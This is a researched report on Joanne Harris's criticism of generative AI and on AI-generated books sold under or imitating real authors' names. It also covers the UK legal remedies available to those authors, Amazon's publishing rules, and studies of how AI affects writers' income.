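# Joanne Harris on AI-generated books, impersonation and the value of authorship

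## Who Joanne Harris is and what Harris has said about AI

Joanne Harris is an Anglo-French novelist, best known for *Chocolat* (1999), and a former chair of the Society of Authors (SoA), the UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators. Since 2023 Harris has publicly objected to generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound after training on large amounts of existing work. The objections are part of a wider dispute between authors and technology companies. Authors object partly because companies have trained the software on books without asking or paying the people who wrote them. They also object to the books it produces, some of which are sold under the names of authors who did not write them. These books cost almost nothing to make, and writers fear that publishers and readers will settle for the cheaper product.

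Joanne Harris has written more than twenty novels, as well as short stories, screenplays, opera libretti, a stage musical and three cookbooks, and has been published in over fifty countries, according to LibraryThing's *Author Interview* (2025). Her novel *Chocolat*, about a wandering chocolate-maker named Vianne Rocher, was shortlisted for the Whitbread Award. It sold more than a million copies after the 2000 film with Juliette Binoche and Johnny Depp, according to Coffey's interview for The Independent, *Author Joanne Harris on new Chocolat prequel*. Harris has also written three sequels and a prequel, *Vianne* (2025).

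Published accounts disagree about when Harris chaired the Society of Authors (SoA). Coffey gives 2020 to 2024, and LibraryThing gives 2018 to 2024. A press release by the Society of Authors (2024) confirms that Harris became chair in 2020 and finished a second two-year term in January 2024. The earlier date probably comes from Harris's time as an ordinary member of the Management Committee, the union's elected board. The Bookseller's *Dennis, Hoffman and Womack join SoA management committee* lists Harris as a member while David Donachie was chair. In the farewell post *Leaving the Chair…*, Harris counts seven years of service in all.

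In that post, Harris also wrote that the chair "doesn’t have the power to make unilateral decisions", because the full committee makes them. She listed "the ethical use of AI" among the union's concerns, next to copyright and fair contracts, but didn't set out her own view on it. So the positions that the SoA took during those four years are evidence of the committee's views, and only indirectly of Harris's. The union's campaigns since January 2024 are even weaker evidence of her views, except where she signed something.

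### Generative AI and the books people make with it

A text generator such as ChatGPT uses a language model, a program that estimates which word, or fragment of a word, comes next in a stretch of text. During training, a company feeds the model enormous quantities of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to what the writer wrote. To produce text, the model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the passage and repeats. Books make good training material because they are long, mostly well edited, and coherent over hundreds of pages.

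In *On why we write stories, and while we should reject gen-AI*, an essay on her website, Harris calls the result "just a predictive algorithm". That is a fair short description of the stage above, but it leaves out that companies then train the model on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results. After that, the "most likely" next fragment is no longer simply the one that was most common in the library.

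In this report, an AI-generated book is one whose text came mostly from generative AI, whatever name is on the cover. An AI-assisted book is one that a person wrote while using AI for tasks such as research, editing or suggestions. Companies sell software for both. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, an announcement of a survey-based report on fiction, names Sudowrite and Novelcrafter as tools for brainstorming and editing a novel, and Qyx AI Book Creator and Squibler as tools that can draft a whole one.

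The SoA relies on much the same line. *AI and copyright*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, describes the "Human Authored" scheme that the union runs with the Authors Guild in the United States. Authors who sign a declaration that generative AI did not produce their work may put a logo on it. They may still use AI for spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming and research. The scheme depends on the author's word, and some cases are awkward, such as a novelist who rewrites every page of a machine draft, which goes well beyond brainstorming.

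Harris makes no such allowance in her essay, even for a novelist who uses a chatbot to look something up. She rejects the argument that generative AI is "just a tool", like the printing press or the word processor. But nearly all her examples are of finished output, so it is hard to tell whether she would object to everything the union's scheme permits.

Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) is Amazon's service through which anyone can publish an e-book or a printed book without a publisher, and no editor reviews the book before it goes on sale. That openness has helped writers whom publishing houses had overlooked, but it also lets people quickly produce and sell books made with a text generator. *Advertising with AI*, a study of how sellers present the authorship of books made with ChatGPT, reports that machine-written titles arrived so fast that in September 2023 Amazon limited each author to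 three new books a day, which still allows more than a thousand a year.

### Books3 and the Meta letter

In the same month, Harris made her earliest documented complaint about AI. The American magazine *The Atlantic* had reported on Books3, a dataset of more than 191,000 books that companies had used to develop AI systems without the authors' permission. Writers searched the list for their own titles. *My novel was stolen by a robot* (Barr, 2023), a 27 September column by a novelist who had found his own book there, quotes Harris's Twitter post: "Eighteen of my books are on this database". Harris added that they had "already been used to train AI without my consent".

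In the post, Harris claims that the eighteen titles were on the list and that a company had trained a model on them. Anyone with access to the list could check the first claim. The second depends on the reporting about who used Books3, because a dataset doesn't record which models were trained on it. Barr names Meta and OpenAI as users, though Harris did not name any. Barr also points out that Harris was still chair of the SoA at the time, but Harris wrote about "my books" and "my consent", expressing an author's grievance rather than the union's policy.

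The grievance is easy to understand, since eighteen books is most of a career. It is narrower than it may look, because a writer can object to a book being used in training even if nobody ever sells a machine-written novel, and the objection would be much weaker if companies asked first and paid.

The second episode began on 20 March 2025, when The Atlantic reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had trained its AI models on LibGen, a pirate library of over 7.5 million books, about forty times the size of Books3. According to Engadget's *British authors want Meta to answer for alleged copyright infringement*, that article prompted an open letter from the Society of Authors to Lisa Nandy, the UK culture secretary. In *Protect authors' livelihoods from the unlicensed use of their work*, the union demanded that the government hold Meta to account over the alleged use of authors' work without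 permission or payment. Harris signed it, as did Kazuo Ishiguro, Tom Stoppard, Sarah Waters and Richard Osman. The Independent later reported that more than 12,000 authors had backed the petition.

By then Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin, a crime novelist, had succeeded Harris as chair and signed in that role. Harris signed as one of many authors. Her signature shows that she agreed with the demand, but the union wrote it. The letter is about how Meta obtained and used books, and a government could meet all its demands without removing any AI-generated books from sale.

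### The 2025 interview and the essay

Harris goes further in the interview with Coffey, published in May 2025 to mark the release of *Vianne*, where she calls AI an "existential threat". She means a threat to the creative industries rather than to the survival of humanity. She says that AI is already replacing illustrators, translators and others, and accuses the British government of "chasing this illusion that AI is the future". She also says that people make art to communicate with other people, and that machine work may be cheaper but "won’t be better".

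In the interview, Harris expects that as machine-made material spreads, AI systems will feed on one another's output and the quality will fall until only "garbage" remains. She compares this to a culture in a petri dish, which multiplies until "it runs out of food". She fears that the industry may also have died by then.

Researchers call this model collapse. A model trained on another model's text picks up its errors and loses some of the rarer features of human writing, and each further round makes the loss worse. The effect appears in experiments where machine text replaces human text. Companies can avoid much of it by keeping human writing in the training data and filtering the rest, and models have kept improving so far. If writers are counting on the technology to get worse this way, they will probably be disappointed.

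Harris seems to allow for this in the essay, writing that machine work is mediocre now but "*will* get better if companies continue to train it on authentic human work". The two forecasts are compatible, since both make the quality of machine writing depend on a supply of human writing. In the interview, Harris warns of a flood of worsening material that brings down the industry. Harris argues in the essay that even good machine writing would be "just a simulation of life", so better quality would not answer the complaint.

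The essay is undated, but it was online by October 2026 and may be older or newer than the interview. It is Harris's longest statement on the subject and by far the angriest. Harris argues that art is a way for people to share their experience, that companies built generative AI to replace the people who make art, and that the technology is "killing" individual voices, originality and the profession of artist. She compares its products to sausages made from reclaimed meat. Harris ends by urging readers to make and defend human art while they still can.

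Some of Harris's claims are better supported than others. The Books3 and LibGen reporting supports the complaint that companies took work "often without the artist's consent". Harris also writes that regular use of AI inhibits brain function "as much as alcohol abuse", especially in teenagers, but cites no study for the comparison. The rest of the argument does not depend on this strong medical claim.

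### Amazon and fake books

Harris does not mention Amazon or KDP in the essay or the interview, and she does not report a fake book on sale under her name. The closest she comes is a reference in the essay to "the terrible books", in a list of bad AI products that also includes magazine-style articles and pictures of Donald Trump as Jesus. She does not say which books she means, who sold them, or whether they carried a false name, so the phrase could mean forgeries or just bad novels by ChatGPT users who weren't impersonating anyone.

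Barr, not Harris, warned in the 2023 column that companies could turn stolen books into "acres of fakes which will further impoverish writers". Harris's contribution to the column is the post about the eighteen books.

Harris also appears to have dealt with another kind of AI fakery. According to a notice on Harris's website, there have been "a lot of bogus AI requests", and people who write in are asked to give their name, contact number and full details of the event they are planning. These fake invitations waste an author's time but do not deceive book buyers.

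Harris also has accounts on Bluesky and Tumblr and sends out a monthly newsletter. She may have commented on Amazon or counterfeit books in any of them, but no such remark has been found. Her documented objections concern the use of books in AI training, the replacement of creative workers and the purpose of art. Evidence about books falsely published under an author's name has to come from other authors.

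## Books sold under or imitating real authors' names

An author who complains of "fake books" may mean one of several practices. In false attribution, somebody sells a book under the name of an author who did not write it. An imitation title carries another name but copies a real book's title, subject or look so that buyers mistake it for the original or a companion to it. Somebody may also use a text generator to imitate an author's style and publish the result under a different name. Fraudsters also write to other writers in a famous author's name and ask for money, with no book on sale. A remedy for one of these practices often does not address the others.

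### Books under an author's own name

In August 2023 a reader looking for work by Jane Friedman, an American writer on the publishing business, found books under her name that she had not written. Friedman (2023) listed five of them on her blog, including *How to Write and Publish an eBook Quickly and Make Money*. Amazon was selling them, and they also appeared on her official profile at Goodreads, Amazon's site for logging and reviewing books.

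The fakes deceived buyers who wanted Friedman's advice. Those buyers lost the price of a book, but Friedman stood to lose more. She told NPR in *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* that she earns most of her money from paid newsletters and classes. A beginner who reads a fake and decides that Friedman has nothing useful to teach will not buy those either.

Friedman did not know who had made the books, but she inferred, with good reason, that AI wrote them. She had often asked ChatGPT what Jane Friedman would say about a topic, and the opening pages read like its answers. According to Quartz, the books imitated her style without copying text from her own.

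False attribution is much older than AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin recounts that in 1913 an author successfully sued a British magazine for putting his name to a story by a grocer's assistant. Text generators make such forgery easier, because a forger can produce dozens of books without writing them and needs only a few sales of each. The Decoder reports that Eric Topol, a prominent American doctor and scientist, has warned of dozens of cookbooks and health books on Amazon that use his name and image without his consent. One buyer said they had bought a book because they trusted Topol's name and were disappointed by the content. Bad health advice under a doctor's name could also harm readers' health.

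### Why Friedman struggled to get the books removed

Friedman complained to Amazon that the books used her name and reputation without her consent. Lewis Silkin explains that Amazon asks anyone using its intellectual property reporting tools for evidence of a copyright or trade mark.

Copyright didn't help Friedman, because she had not written the forged books and the forger had not copied passages from her real ones. Her remaining option was trade mark law. Amazon asked for "any trademark registration numbers that relate to your claim", and Friedman replied that she had no trade mark for her name. Amazon closed the case and said that the books would stay on sale.

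Some authors can register their names. Lewis Silkin says registration makes it relatively easy to have products taken down, but may be impractical or too expensive for many authors. Friedman wasn't sure her name would qualify, since other published authors share it. But her complaint was that somebody had lied about who wrote the books, and Amazon's process didn't cover that.

Friedman published her account on 7 August, and by the next morning the titles had disappeared from both sites. She credited this largely to her standing in the trade. She thought her membership of the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, might also have helped, because its staff can contact people at Amazon directly. But a well-known name may not be enough. Topol says he reported his fakes several times and got only generic links in reply. Another author told Friedman that she had reported 29 illegitimate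 books in one week, so even a process that always worked would take a writer a lot of time.

### Imitation titles and unwanted biographies

The British comedian Rhys James found a different sort of fake in July 2025, two weeks before his memoir *You'll Like It When You Get There* came out. The Bookseller (2025) reports that Amazon was selling several apparently AI-generated books about him, at £7.99 for an e-book and up to £13.99 for a paperback. One gave his name as Rhys Jones. In a TikTok video, James ranked the books by how likely he was to buy each one by accident.

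James called them "AI slop versions" of his book, but the ones The Bookseller lists have the titles of biographies. The memoir was not yet in the shops, but their makers could do without its text and rely on its publicity to send people to Amazon to search for James's name. The Bookseller found similar listings for the broadcaster Julia Bradbury and the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar, who both had books due that September. A buyer in a hurry gets the wrong book, and the author may lose a sale in the weeks around the launch. Nobody has published sales figures for the James biographies, so it is unclear how often this happens.

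In 2023 Amazon recommended an invented biography of Rory Cellan-Jones, a former BBC technology correspondent, to Cellan-Jones himself. The company was therefore promoting the book as well as stocking it.

Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, learned from an acquaintance in 2026 that a biography of her had been released nearly a year earlier. Hill's article, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* (2026), describes a 90-page hardback costing $26.99 that mixed public facts with remarks that could apply to anyone. The book also described at length her elaborate coffee-making, which is actually her husband's habit.

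Hill's case doesn't really fit any of the four practices. The book was a bad unauthorised biography, and people are generally allowed to write those. Nobody claimed that Hill had written it, and it did not copy one of her books. The main victims are buyers who expected research, and Hill herself if readers believe the mistakes.

Imitation titles predate AI writing tools. The Bookseller was covering summaries and workbooks of newly published books in 2022, when one user called the people behind them "leech publishers". Some of those books contained only a few hundred words. ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year. Mary Rasenberger, the chief executive of the Authors Guild, told NPR in 2024 that scam books had been a problem on Amazon for years but had multiplied in recent months. When Marie Arana checked Amazon the day after her history *LatinoLand* came out, a "summary" credited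 to Clara Bailey was listed directly beneath it. With AI, sellers can now fill a whole book and have it ready before the real one comes out.

Some imitations also come close to false attribution. The technology journalist Joanna Stern released *I Am Not a Robot* in May 2026 and within days found ten AI-generated imitations on Apple Books. Their covers used the same blue, yellow and red as hers, and one gave the author as "Joana Stern", with one *n*. They disappeared quickly after Stern contacted Apple, according to Daring Fireball, but a month later at least three more had appeared.

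### Imitating an author's style

If someone asks a chatbot for a novel in the manner of Joanne Harris and publishes it under another name, the book doesn't deceive buyers about whether Harris wrote it, though they may wrongly assume that a person did. Any harm to Harris comes from competition, because readers who like her books could get something similar elsewhere. Human writers have always imitated one another, and many learn their craft that way, so this is the hardest of the four practices to call wrong. But AI now lets people who could not write a decent imitation themselves produce one.

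UK law offers imitated authors little protection. Lewis Silkin thinks it is unclear whether a book generated "in the style of" an author infringes that author's copyright. According to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, the government accepts that people have limited control over their style. Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* reports that a House of Lords committee called for legal protection against AI output "in the style of" a creator, with room for parody, satire, journalism and biography.

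A rule against imitating authors would be difficult to enforce. If it covered all imitation, it would apply to any novelist who loved *Chocolat* and wrote about a sweet shop. Limiting it to AI imitation would exempt that novelist, but a court would then have to determine how somebody wrote a book, often with only the writer's word as evidence.

### Emails in an author's name

In *A Scammer Spent Six Weeks Pretending to Be Me*, the thriller writer John Marrs describes how an impostor used his name to email an Australian author for six weeks. The dozens of long, articulate emails praised her memoir and discussed the craft of writing. The impostor then introduced a "publicist", using the name of a real one Marrs had once worked with. This "publicist" asked for AU$5,800 for a four-month marketing campaign. Before paying anything, the author contacted Marrs to ask whether he had really been emailing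 her.

Here the people deceived are other writers, often self-published or at the start of their careers, and they can lose far more than the price of a book. *If a Famous Author Calls, Hang Up*, a post on the Writer Beware blog, describes one who paid a fake marketer over £2,000 and got little more than inactive followers and emails to random addresses. In another version, the "famous author" recommends a literary agent, also an impostor, who likes the manuscript but wants a paid editor to polish it first. Victoria Strauss, who writes the blog, posed as a beginner and was asked for $790. The author whose name the fraudsters use may lose some goodwill and has to answer worried strangers.

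Strauss attributes the recent wave, which began in the spring and summer of 2025, to AI. She had described a simpler form of the fraud in September 2024. Her best evidence for AI use is that the fraudsters send more friendly messages than most people would write by hand to someone who might never pay. An email from "Stephen King" that still contained the instruction "[something specific you liked...]" is weaker evidence, because an ordinary mailing template can go wrong in the same way. Marrs does not say that AI wrote his impostor's emails, though he jokes that the fake John Marrs "had a better way with words than the real one".

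The bogus requests that Harris's website warns about resemble this fraud, except that there the established author is the target.

### Remedies in UK law

Section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives a person the right not to have a literary work "falsely attributed to him as author". The claimant must show that the work was falsely attributed to them, expressly or by implication, and that the defendant issued copies to the public. The claimant does not need a registered name or proof of financial loss. Whoever issues the copies is liable even if they believed the attribution. A business that only stocks or sells copies is liable if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the attribution was false. The right lasts until 20 years after the person's death.

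This fits Friedman's complaint much better than Amazon's form did. Lewis Silkin says an author would have "a clear claim" against somebody who generated a book and put the author's name on it. A platform may also be liable, especially if it keeps selling the book after the author reports it.

Section 84 probably applies even if a machine wrote the text. The Act's separate right to be named as author applies only to "copyright" works and excludes computer-generated ones, but section 84 has neither limit. If the government abolished copyright in computer-generated works, as RPC reports it would like to, an author could on this reading still sue over a false attribution.

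The right does not apply when the seller puts another name on the cover. The books about James, Cellan-Jones and Hill did not name them as authors. Section 84 also seems not to cover private emails, because sending them does not issue copies to the public, so Marrs's correspondent would have had to treat the matter as ordinary fraud. A claimant also needs somebody to sue, and Hill could not find out who had made the biography of her, according to Six Colors' *Unauthorized AI biographies are all over Amazon*, although she interviewed a retired cybersecurity consultant who had produced hundreds of other AI books.

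Authors can also sue for passing off, a wrong that judges developed to stop traders from presenting their goods as someone else's. The claimant must prove goodwill (a reputation that attracts customers), a misrepresentation that deceives a substantial number of those customers, and actual or likely damage.

Alan Clark, a Member of Parliament and well-known diarist, used both remedies in 1998. The London *Evening Standard* had been running a weekly parody called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary" beside Clark's photograph. An introductory sentence named the real writer, Peter Bradshaw, in capitals. According to O'Hanlon's *Law report* (1998), the judge held that a substantial number of readers would still think Clark was the author, and that the mistake had to be more than momentary to count. Clark won an injunction and the right to seek damages. The judge added that the paper could keep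 publishing parodies if it made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough.

Passing off can therefore cover some books that section 84 might miss. Under English law, Stern could point to the copied title and cover colours. James would have more trouble, because a seller who openly presents a book as a biography is not obviously claiming that it is James's memoir. James would need evidence that many buyers had confused the two or thought he had approved the book. Hill's case would be weaker still, and a first-time novelist with no reputation yet might fail at the first step. The Clark case also involved witnesses and expert evidence, which would be expensive in a dispute over a £7.99 e-book.

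Authors are better protected in some US states, which recognise a right of publicity. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, this right protects the commercial value of a person's name without proof that anyone was confused. The UK government told Parliament in March 2026 that it would launch a consultation in the summer on "digital replicas", AI copies of a person's likeness. On 1 September it was still promising one, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*. If the eventual law allows for biography, as the Lords committee wants, it may not help James or Hill.

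### Amazon's rules and the demand for labels

Since September 2023, Amazon has required people who publish through KDP to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* count material as AI-generated if a tool created it, even if the author then edited it heavily. Authors need not declare using AI to brainstorm, or to check and improve their own writing. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies of the rule with the current page and found the same wording throughout, although a trade article claimed that Amazon had tightened the rule in 2026.

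Breed's *Publishing on KDP, step by step* explains that publishers use the form to state, separately for text, images and translations, whether AI made some sections or the entire work, and how much they edited the result. Amazon does not show these answers to buyers, according to Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*.

Holloway (2026), however, reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* that Amazon lowered its limit from three new titles a day, set in 2023, to ten a week in 2025 and two a week in each format from 21 September 2026. The current limit allows about a hundred e-books a year. This makes mass production on one account much harder, but it doesn't stop a forger from exploiting one author's launch, which takes only one upload.

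Amazon also requires the copyright holder's written permission for companion books, such as summaries and study guides of copyrighted works, sold outside the United States. The rule does not apply inside the United States, so it would not have kept the *LatinoLand* summary off the American site.

None of these rules would clearly have stopped the books about James. Their makers could have declared the AI text and kept within the limit, and a biography is not a summary of another book. Amazon also has broader rules against misleading descriptions and content that typically disappoints customers. It told The Bookseller that it was investigating the titles, which then came down, but this was after James had complained in public.

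In its defence, Amazon says that it judges books by its guidelines "whether AI-generated or not", and uses proactive and reactive measures to find violations. A spokesperson repeated this to Rogelberg in September 2026 (*‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, 2026). Amazon also states in its *Content Guidelines for Books* that "providing access to the written word is important". The company has introduced identity checks for KDP publishers in the UK, which should at least make repeat offenders easier for Amazon to trace.

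Amazon's even-handedness about how people make books has some merit, but it doesn't justify hiding from customers what publishers have already told the company. A forgery is just as dishonest when a person writes it, and someone who sells a generated cookbook under their own name may be deceiving nobody. Stricter policing also harms genuine writers. In *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors*, Umstattd (2026) describes writers who lose their accounts, all their books and the royalties owed to them, with an explanation too vague to understand.

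The SoA asked for that information in 2023, while Harris was its chair. Its chief executive, Nicola Solomon, called on Amazon to label AI-generated books and let readers filter them out. Amazon collects much of the information that a label would need, but it doesn't show buyers a label based on it or offer a filter. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* reports that the UK government prefers industry-led tools and a working group to immediate legislation making labels compulsory.

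A label on AI-generated books would help readers who want to avoid them more than it would help authors whom forgers impersonate. It would depend on publishers' honesty, and a person willing to put Jane Friedman's name on a book she did not write would presumably also lie about using AI.

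## Whether AI-generated books and text reduce writers' income

Harris's complaint about money concerns the whole trade, not only the authors who lose sales to forged books. In her essay, she says that creators already earn too little and that publishers are "outsourcing" too many jobs to generative AI. She lists illustrators, editors, children's writers, jacket designers, audiobook narrators, copy editors, proofreaders and translators. Novelists for adults, like Harris herself, are not on the list. She predicts that soon "only the most privileged" will be able to afford to stay in the trade.

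### The £7,000 figure

Harris says the average professional author earns less than £7,000 a year. She gives no source, but the number matches a finding in *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022), a survey for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees on writers' behalf. The survey found that people who spend at least half their working time on self-employed writing earned a median of £7,000 from it.

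The median is the income of the writer in the middle when writers are ranked by income. The mean, which is what many people understand by "average", is much higher because a few authors earn a great deal. In the 2018 survey in the same series, published by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, full- and half-time writers received a mean of £21,495 and a median of £3,720 from publishers. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary writer earns, so it was reasonable for Harris to use it, though "less than" should be "about".

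The survey asked about the tax years 2019/20 and 2020/21 and closed in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain the figure. The median had already fallen by about 60% since 2006, after adjusting for inflation. In September 2026, ALCS's *Our response to the Freelancer Champion appointments* (2026) still cited this survey as its most recent research on earnings, so the series has no data from the years when AI could have affected them.

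The survey also had a low response rate. About 60,000 writers received the questionnaire and 2,759 (under 5%) answered, according to The Bookseller's *Median earnings for authors now just £7,000*. The respondents may not be the same people who answered in earlier years.

The same survey gives some support to Harris's remark about privilege. Only 19% of the writers who spent most of their time on writing earned their whole income from it, down from 40% in 2006. The median household income across all respondents was £50,000, and Thomas and colleagues conclude that many authors depend on someone else at home who earns well. Writing therefore already favoured people with other sources of money, before any loss of income to AI.

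### Substitution and market dilution

AI could lower a writer's income in two ways. In substitution, a client or reader chooses AI output over a human's work, as when a publisher generates a book jacket instead of hiring a designer. In market dilution, each author's sales or visibility falls because many more titles compete for the same readers. Dilution is harder to trace, and an author may never know it reduced their sales, whereas a writer who has been replaced can usually name the client who stopped hiring them.

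Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription service, shows dilution clearly because it pays authors from a monthly fund according to how many of their pages subscribers read. Suppose the fund is £1 million and subscribers read 200 million pages, so each page pays 0.5p. A novelist with a million of those pages gets £5,000. If subscribers then read another 50 million pages, all from AI-generated books, and the fund is still £1 million, the rate drops to 0.4p and the novelist gets £4,000 for the same readership.

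But if the AI-generated books attract enough subscribers to raise the fund to £1.25 million, the rate returns to 0.5p and the novelist loses no income.

The result also changes if subscribers read the 50 million AI pages instead of human ones. The total stays at 200 million pages and the rate at 0.5p, but human authors as a group lose £250,000, compared with £200,000 when the AI pages were extra. This substitution affects authors unevenly. A novelist whose readers stay loyal keeps the full £5,000, while another might lose nearly all of their payment.

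### Lost commissions

The SoA surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors in January 2024, Harris's last month as chair, and received 787 responses. A third of translators and a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to AI, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work to AI*, a copy of the union's press release. In January 2026 the SoA and four other creators' groups jointly reported in *Brave New World?* that a third of illustrators had lost commissions, according to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026). Later that year the Association of Illustrators found that the number losing work was still rising, according to The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*.

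The main evidence on novelists' income is a University of Cambridge survey of 258 published novelists, conducted from February to May 2025. Of those surveyed, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. Clementine Collett, who ran the survey, says most authors can't live on novels alone and that freelance copywriting and translation are "rapidly drying up". Novelists can therefore lose income to AI even if nobody buys AI-generated novels. Some respondents also complained of competition from AI-generated books, or of books on Amazon that falsely carried their names.

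People choose whether to answer surveys like these. A translator who has just lost a main client has more reason to respond than one whose work is steady, so the true share could be much lower. It could also be higher if the worst-hit people have left both the trade and the union. Respondents also judge for themselves whether AI caused their losses, and a client may simply have cut its budget. The percentage of people who lost income also doesn't measure how much they lost. The 85% figure is even weaker evidence because it measures what novelists fear.

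Researchers can do better by comparing people who face more competition from AI with people who face less. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) made this comparison among illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. Many of them draw characters from franchises such as Pokémon. Illustrators whose franchises attracted more AI images reduced their uploads more and spread their work over a wider range of franchises. The study measures pictures posted rather than money earned, but its result does not depend on anyone's opinion of why work declined.

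### How many more books there are

The broadest study of supply comes from two business school economists, Imke Reimers of Cornell and Joel Waldfogel of Minnesota. According to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the American research bureau that issued their working paper, monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. The economists drew a representative sample of 333,000 from the roughly 10 million books published in that time, and also collected every title in eight smaller categories, 479,000 books in all.

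Amazon told Kashmir Hill, whose article FlowingData quotes, that its internal figures did not show as large a rise as the economists counted, but it would not share those figures. Until it does, the economists' count is the better evidence. The economists found no similar surge in US copyright registrations up to 2024, but people who publish their own e-books often don't register them.

Reimers and Waldfogel also ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 titles. It found almost no AI text in books released up to 2022, according to Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). The share of new books with some AI text then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. If 60% of 300,000 monthly releases contain AI text, 120,000 don't, about as many as in late 2022. AI could therefore account for nearly all the growth in releases. The exact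 share is uncertain because detectors' accuracy "varies sharply with how the text was produced", according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

The economists judge a book's quality mainly by how many readers have rated it, which really measures use. Most books with AI text do badly by that measure and also get lower star ratings, although the gap in use narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

The latest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that authors who were active before these tools arrived have kept up their output of books written without AI. This is good news for readers who want such books, but less reassuring about income, because an author can publish as much as before and earn less from each book. Authors, whose median income from writing is £7,000 a year, may not stop quickly when the pay gets worse.

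### Whether each book earns less

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined sales of 14,419 self-published e-books in popular genres such as romance, crime and fantasy, all released between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded titles that hardly sold. They ran the full text of each book through the AI-text detector Pangram and matched the results to daily sales figures supplied by a large publisher.

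The researchers found that AI text made up more than a quarter of the prose in 2,880 books, or 20% of the sample. Those books earned only 11.3% of the revenue in the months around their release. A cutoff of half the prose, which is closer to what "AI-generated" means here, leaves 2,168 books. These make up 15% of the titles and earned 7.1% of the revenue. So the typical AI-generated book sells poorly. But books above the lower cutoff went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about a fifth of all sales in the sample by mid-2026, and some reached the top ranks.

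Rogelberg, reporting the study in Fortune, highlighted that over three years the number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half. This drop probably exaggerates the harm to authors, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book in the first quarter was new, but by 2026 many were two or three years old, and most books sell best when they first come out.

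A fairer test in the same study counts each book's revenue from pre-orders until 90 days after release. Revenue per book rose for 2024 releases, then fell below the 2023 level for 2025 releases. In seven of the eight genres, the fall also appears among books with no detected AI text, so it isn't just the result of weak AI-generated books lowering the average.

In the eighth genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror, books without AI text earned 35% more. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that AI reached this genre last and least, as would be expected from dilution. However, one genre is weak evidence, and fantasy may simply have been in fashion. The researchers also found that books without AI text had a smaller lead in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, where authors share a fund as in the invented example.

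The researchers call their comparisons "associational." Revenue fell most in the genres where AI spread most, but something else about those genres could be responsible. The study compares different books from year to year rather than following the same authors, so it can't show how much any novelist's income changed. Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book might not appear among Amazon's related titles because so many AI-generated books crowd it out. That is plausible, but the researchers could not see Amazon's recommendations or search results.

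Even so, this is the strongest evidence yet for dilution, and it may matter in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued Meta over the training of its models and lost, partly because they had no evidence of dilution. The US judge, Vince Chhabria, suggested that dilution could decide whether such training counts as fair use.

### Coral Hart's 370 books

The South African writer Coral Hart (a pseudonym) has published more than 370 books since February 2025, many of them romances, under more than ten other pen names. Before that, Hart had spent 14 years in publishing and written several dozen books without AI. According to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), Hart estimates having sold over a million copies in total and earned more than US$1 million so far in 2026.

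Hart chooses the concept, style and characters and outlines the chapters. AI then drafts the whole book in one sequence, and further rounds of AI editing fix dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes change colour. A human proofreader does some rewriting and removes signs of AI. Of the jobs on Harris's list, AI replaces the editor's, but a proofreader is still paid.

If Hart's figures are right, the average title has sold about 2,700 copies and brought in about $2,700 this year. A novelist who published one such book a year could not live on it, but Hart publishes about 18 a month, so none of them needs to be a hit. Only one has reached Amazon's top 100. Hart aims most of them at particular groups of readers identified through market research.

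Nobody has confirmed the totals, and they have grown very fast. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a February 2026 report that credited Hart with more than 200 romances in a year and about 50,000 copies sold, or about 250 per title. Either sales rose sharply in 2026 or the later figure includes books and formats that the earlier one left out. On a single account, Hart's pace would exceed Amazon's new limit of two titles a week in each format.

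Producers of AI text can make money without publishing many books. In the study's sample, the highest-earning producer had only eight titles, on which customers spent $1.7 million, including Amazon's share.

### Gains to readers and to authors who use AI

More books can benefit readers even when the average book gets worse, because readers can skip the bad ones. Economists measure the benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what readers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. According to NBER, this surplus rose by about 5% with the extra books included, but would have fallen by 13% if average quality had dropped without any increase in the number of books.

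The estimates have come down, though. In the January version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half. In a later revision they put the increase at 7% for 2025, and in the latest they write "only modestly". The gain comes mostly from middling books, which suits people who read a lot of romance or crime novels. It also depends on readers being able to find the books they want easily, and it doesn't compensate authors whose sales fall.

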